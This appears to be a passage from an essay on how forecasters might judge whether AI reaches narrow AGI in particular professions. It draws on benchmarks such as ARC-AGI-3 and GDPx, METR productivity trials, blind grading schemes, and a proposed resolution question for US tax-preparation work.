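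Both of Astra's scores are legitimate. The 99.9% is the better guide to what the model can achieve, because an employer would use the best software available. The 62.7% from the standard harness is better for comparing models, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with that harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that a widely shared comparison set Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although Sol's score came from the standard harness. TNW had made the same mistake. With the standard harness for both models, the rise was from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

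The result bears on one part of the working definition, the ability to handle unfamiliar tasks. With the adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their advantage here, because earlier systems needed much more trial and error. But the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize says it isn't claiming that Astra is AGI. In October, Hong and colleagues found that the same model couldn't produce acceptable work on any of Epoch AI's own office tasks. A model can therefore get a near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 and still be unable to do a job, and the score's likelihood ratio for any particular profession should be small.

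Low scores can also mislead. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* describes GDPx, a test that the research firm SemiAnalysis released on November 2. It covers eleven fields and allows up to eight hours for each task. One finance task involves searching about 2,000 files on the purchase of a snack company. The best model scored 12% overall, and nearly every model scored zero in finance and law. That looks like strong evidence against narrow AGI in those two fields, and it would be stronger with results from competent lawyers and accountants under the same time limit. In cybersecurity, biology and alignment, safety filters lowered some models' scores, so those scores don't reflect ability alone.

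### Feeling faster and being faster

*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), a study of Microsoft's programmers, divides the evidence on AI assistance into what programmers report, how they perform on controlled tasks, and what they ship. Self-reports are the most common, probably because they are the easiest to collect.

Developers' own estimates of how much AI speeds them up can be far off, as a trial METR ran in early 2025 showed. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided which ones they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers thought AI had made them faster, overestimating its benefit by about 40 percentage points on average.

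The slowdown is out of date, though people still cite it. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first. Those ten took 18% less time with AI, and the newcomers took 4% less, although both confidence intervals included no effect. METR considers these figures unreliable. Some enthusiasts refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their tasks without AI, and 30% to 50% of the developers surveyed said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. Leaving out such tasks makes AI look less useful than it is, and the problem gets worse as AI improves.

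METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which every participant used AI, so people had less reason to stay away than if they might have had to work without it. METR randomly gave them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. They had eight hours of their own working time to make a program for training a model run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. But the result compares two models on a single task scored by speed, and it can't show how much either model helps compared with working without AI.

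Speed is also different from value. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. The gap makes sense if people use AI for extra tasks, such as making an attractive dashboard, that would have taken a long time by hand but don't matter much. METR staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains in value. Seven respondents claimed gains of at least tenfold on two or more questions. METR could inspect the public output of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

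Figures for finished work are less impressive. UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* reports on a Harvard study of more than 700 companies up to March 2026. After the companies introduced coding agents, their programmers wrote 30% more code, but their completion rate for tasks and major features didn't change significantly. Review had become the bottleneck. Changes took 49% longer to get from submission into the product, and reviewers asked for corrections nearly twice as often.

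AI can help people finish more work. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) cites a randomised trial of 4,867 developers at three companies, in which productivity rose by 26% on average. Junior developers got most of the gain. Senior developers who knew their code well got little or none, and theirs is the competence a narrow AGI would have to match, which an average can easily hide.

Even a perfect measurement of uplift would be only loosely related to narrow AGI. If AI takes over two thirds of an engineer's work, the engineer can work three times as fast, but the AI still can't do the job. A 20-fold increase in finished, useful work would be much better evidence, because it would leave the engineer very little to do on each task. If a field uses AI heavily for a year and completes no more work than before, that counts against the claim, though less so if reviewers who haven't yet adapted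 are holding the work up.

### A blind test on a field's ordinary work

Good evidence for narrow AGI is something that would be rare if no AI could do most professions. No AI can do most professions today, yet announcements, puzzle scores and reports of faster work are already common, so they are weak evidence.

The best evidence would come from a random sample of a field's real work. An AI would do the sampled jobs, and experienced professionals would grade the results alongside human work without knowing which was which. Random sampling is important because the way people choose tasks for a test can skew its results. When Epoch AI first tried this kind of exercise, a researcher picked three tasks, mostly from his own work, to cover the main difficulties that AI faces. The AI failed all three. That was informative about his job, but choosing difficult tasks may make AI look worse than it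 is, just as choosing easily graded ones may make it look better.

If the graders accept the AI's work as often as the professionals', that is strong evidence for the claim. Suppose a narrow AGI would have an 80% chance of achieving this and a lesser system a 5% chance. The result is then 16 times as likely with a narrow AGI, which would raise a forecaster's probability for the claim from 20% to 80%. Failure at a whole category of job should count against the claim, even if the AI's average is high.

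Graders can be fooled, and omissions are the hardest faults to spot. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a test of tax work with 50 simulated cases, gives the example of Anna, who had moved out of her condo in August 2024. She asked whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. An AI agent correctly told her that either date would meet the residence requirement for a tax break on up to $250,000 of profit. But it didn't mention that she would stop meeting the requirement around the end of August 2027, which she would need to know if the sale were delayed. A grader who checked only the answer to Anna's question would have passed it.

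### Tasks that didn't exist during training

A system can also do well because it has practised very similar tasks. In an earlier example, two leading models scored lower on new tasks that Mercor wrote in the style of a public test. New tasks are often harder for people too, so it is more useful to measure how much further the AI's score falls than theirs.

A change in tax law tests whether an AI can handle unfamiliar tasks, as the working definition requires. Suppose graders accept 92% of the AI's work and 94% of human preparers' work before a new law, and 80% and 90% in the month after it. The AI's 12-point drop, compared with four points for the preparers, suggests that it was relying on practice with the old law, so a forecaster should lower their probability of narrow AGI. If both had dropped by four points, the forecaster should raise it.

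It's hard to be sure that a task is new to a model. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, an April 2025 conversation between Cotra and Narayanan, Cotra had looked for good tests of how efficiently AI learns and found none, because outsiders don't know what a model has already seen. Narayanan suggested giving a model a phrasebook for a language missing from its training data. Cotra had read such a study and found it unsatisfying, since the model never became fluent. The test is also much narrower than learning a job, since it involves only a few hundred sentences from a book.

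### Months of work without a rescue

Testing an AI on a sample of separate jobs can't show whether it will notice in June that it misunderstood a client in February. Showing that would require giving the AI a practice's whole caseload for several months, with no expert correcting it. An audit at the end could compare its mistakes with those of the previous staff.

An AI's record of work without a serious mistake would be excellent evidence if it covered enough jobs. After *n* jobs without such a mistake, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence, which is 1.5% for 200 jobs. Showing with the same confidence that the AI makes a serious mistake in fewer than one job in a thousand would take about 3,000 jobs in a row without one.

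Every rescue by an expert counts against the claim, especially if the rate of rescues doesn't fall over time. Some rescues are easy to miss. A client may quietly correct a wrong figure, or engineers from the company that made the AI may watch it more closely than they would a product already sold. The practice might also send difficult clients elsewhere. A forecaster should therefore ask what happened to every job the practice was offered, not just the ones the AI completed.

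### Acceptance by people who pay for the mistakes

An insurer that covers tax advice from an AI, with no human checking it, will lose money if the advice is bad. If it charges no more than it would for a competent preparer, it must have good reason to think the AI is about as safe. Suppose there is a 30% chance that an insurer offers such cover at that price by December if a narrow AGI for tax work arrives, and a 3% chance if it doesn't. An offer would then be 10 times as likely if the AGI arrives, so seeing one should raise a 20% forecast of its arrival to 71%. If no insurer makes such an offer, the forecast should fall only to about 15%, because insurers need years of claims data and may be slow to cover even an excellent system.

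Employers provide similar evidence when they hand over the work to AI, but not when they only buy the tool. About 95% of the companies in the Harvard study had introduced coding agents, but people still wrote and reviewed most of the code. Researchers at OpenAI said they would give up much of their team to keep their agents, but an assistant can be that valuable without being able to work alone.

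An employer may also accept worse work because it's cheap, and a regulator may refuse good work because voters dislike the idea of AI doing it. A regulator's approval would be strong evidence only if it let the AI practise across the whole field on the same terms as a licensed human. Permission for a supervised trial, like the one for acne prescriptions in Utah, is much weaker evidence.

### Whether there is a milestone to observe

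Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that any of this could identify AGI. In AI as Normal Technology, they contrast AGI with the Manhattan Project, which had an obvious milestone in an unmistakable explosion with immediate effects. They argue that AGI has no such milestone, because nothing special happens at any particular level of ability. The effects that make people care about AGI would not be immediate either, because they depend on how businesses and governments use the system as well as on the system itself. Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that one can judge only in retrospect whether a system was AGI, and that a company's declaration of AGI gives nobody a reason to act.

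They use OpenAI's o3, which some commentators called AGI in 2025, to illustrate the problem. A better version of o3 could become superhuman at chess just by downloading a chess engine. It might satisfy several definitions of AGI and still fail badly at many real-world tasks.

This is a good argument against looking for the day AGI arrives, but it is less persuasive about a single field. One could list the jobs that tax practices did last year and take a fair sample of them, which nobody can do for everything humans do. The pass mark would still be a convention, and a system that scores 91% isn't different in kind from one that scores 89%. The same is true of a driving test, which is still a sensible way to decide who may drive. A tax practice could likewise use the AI's result to decide whether to stop checking its returns.

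The part about effects still holds, because an AI could pass a fair test of tax work in 2027 and change very little that year. But the working definition requires only that such a system exist.

They also point out that the human job keeps changing, because when AI makes some tasks easy, people move to others. In her conversation with Narayanan, Cotra gives the example of counting how many open problems on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, AI solves instead of people. Once AI can solve a certain type of problem, programmers will use it for every problem of that type, and only the ones it can't solve will stay open. The AI would then seem to be making no progress. A fair test therefore needs to fix the mix of jobs at a particular date.

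### What would change a sceptic's mind

Narayanan's main claim in the conversation is that the outside world puts a speed limit on AI. He thinks AI has to learn many skills in real organisations, where mistakes are expensive and people are reluctant to be test subjects. Cotra and Narayanan then look for observations that would tell their views apart. He agrees that several would count heavily against his:

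- an AI that learns a real-world skill almost entirely in the lab, such as driving or drafting a legal complaint after talking to the client
- an agent that can reliably shop or plan a wedding, even if it is too slow and expensive to sell
- a general personal assistant that works well straight away, by 2025 or 2026
- AI companies letting their own systems lead teams, buy supplies and move large sums of money

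In August 2026, AI was still far from being able to plan a wedding, by Cotra's own reckoning. The last item is harder to judge. METR's investigation at Anthropic is the closest anyone outside has come to the inside view she described. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes her as saying Anthropic seems to have passed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. But a company can speed up a great deal while people keep making the decisions, as they apparently still do at Anthropic.

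Outsiders can't see most of METR's best evidence, so they have to treat its conclusion as the evidence. They can ask how likely METR was to reach that conclusion if it were false. According to Zvi, the team hadn't expected a large speed-up, which makes wishful thinking a less likely explanation.

Cotra and Narayanan also disagree about unreliable agents. Narayanan thinks making them reliable will probably take a long time, though he doesn't think it has to. Cotra suspects that AI lacks one or two abilities, such as noticing its own errors and learning from few examples, and that reliability could improve quickly once it has them. If she's right, an agent's poor record in June is only weak evidence of how agents will perform in December. It would be better to measure how often the agent catches its own mistakes before anyone points them out.

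Narayanan dislikes relying on yes-or-no forecasts because a question precise enough to settle is usually very narrow. He prefers to collect many indicators and judge which view of the world they fit. That is sensible for a claim as broad as his speed limit, but for a single field, a carefully written question can be precise and still cover most of what matters.

### A question someone could settle

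Tax work for individuals is a good field to try, because it is bounded and practices keep records of what they did. The question could be: "Will an AI system be able to do individual income tax work in the United States as well as a competent preparer by December 31, 2027?" It needs resolution criteria, the written rules that decide the answer:

- The field is everything that individuals and households pay a preparer to do about federal and state income tax, including returns, planning advice and replies to letters from the tax authorities. It excludes business returns and court cases.
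- An independent organisation draws 200 jobs at random from those that clients bring to at least 20 practices in 2027. Each kind of job keeps the share it had in 2026.
- The AI starts with what the client sent. It can ask questions, and a go-between passes on the client's answers without adding advice. No tax expert helps, and the developer can't alter the system after the draw.
- Three experienced preparers grade each job without knowing whether a person or the AI did it. A job passes if at least two of them would send the work to the client unchanged.
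- The answer is yes if at least 180 of the 200 jobs pass, and at least 75% of the jobs pass in every category with 20 or more in the sample.
- The AI's average cost per job, including failed attempts, is no higher than what the practices charged.
- The AI finishes by December 31, 2027, and the graders by March 31, 2028. If developers slow down on purpose and no system passes, the answer is no. If nobody runs the test, the question is void.

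The size of the sample determines how much luck matters. For a system that passes 90% of the time, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 200) ≈ 0.042

or about four percentage points either way. With only 20 jobs it would be 13 points. A system whose true pass rate is 86% would have about a 6% chance of reaching 180 passes, and one at 94% would almost certainly reach it. A system at exactly 90% would succeed only a little more than half the time. Forecasters should therefore look at the score as well as the verdict, since 179 and 181 are practically the same result.

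The 90% mark assumes that competent preparers would reach it. Graders find fault with human work too, and if they would accept only 85% of the preparers' jobs, the mark is too high for a test of competence. The organisers should try the grading on human work before the year begins and use the results to set the mark. The 75% limit for each category stops a system from passing with excellent returns and hopeless planning advice. If a category has 20 jobs, a system that passes 90% of such jobs would fall below the limit only about 1% of the time.

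A company might have a good enough system in its lab and not submit it, so a "no" would be weaker evidence than a "yes". Also, 200 jobs are too few to rule out rare disasters, which only months of real work could reveal.

### Indicators to watch in each field

Most fields won't have a test like this in 2027, so forecasters will have to rely on partial signs. They should change their probabilities only to the extent that a sign differs from what they already expected. For example, OpenAI's agents completed 35% of internal research tasks of four to eight hours in October 2026. If their odds of success grow by the same factor as they did between March and October, the figure will be about 66% in May 2027. A forecaster whose probability already assumes this trend shouldn't change it much if the figure is 66%, but should if it is 85% or 45%.

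The same calculation gives about 80% on the Remote Labor Index in June. The other readings below are rougher judgements. One new model may also improve several rows at once, in which case those improvements shouldn't count as separate evidence about AI in general.

| Field | What to watch | Move up if | Move down if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | OpenAI's agents on internal tasks of four to eight hours | they succeed at least 80% of the time by May 2027, with no type of work far behind | they succeed less than half the time |
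| AI research | outside investigations of AI companies | AI regularly chooses and completes important research without people directing it | AI still mainly assists people in the autumn |
| Legal research | law tasks in GDPx, where nearly every model scored zero | a model passes half of them by the summer, and lawyers accept its work in a blind test | the best models remain below 10% |
| Tax work | blind grading of ordinary jobs, before and after a change in the law | graders accept 90%, and the AI copes with the change as well as preparers do | its score falls much further than theirs |
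| Family medicine | trials with real patients in which the AI also chooses the treatment | several thousand visits pass with no more serious errors than doctors make | doctors still have to step in about once in 100 visits |
| Driving | driverless cars on freeways and around roadworks | California lifts its ban, and six months pass without a car entering a closed work zone | the same fault causes another recall or suspension |
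| Mathematics as a whole profession | who chooses the problems and explains the results | mathematicians adopt a theory that an AI proposed and explained clearly by itself | experts still have to find the important ideas and rewrite the proofs |
| Freelance digital work | the Remote Labor Index | the best score is well above 80% by June, across nearly all categories | it is still below 60% |
| Office work | Epoch AI's tests on its own work, where Hong found that none of six models met the staff standard in November | most of the work is good enough to use unchanged | every finished product still needs revision |
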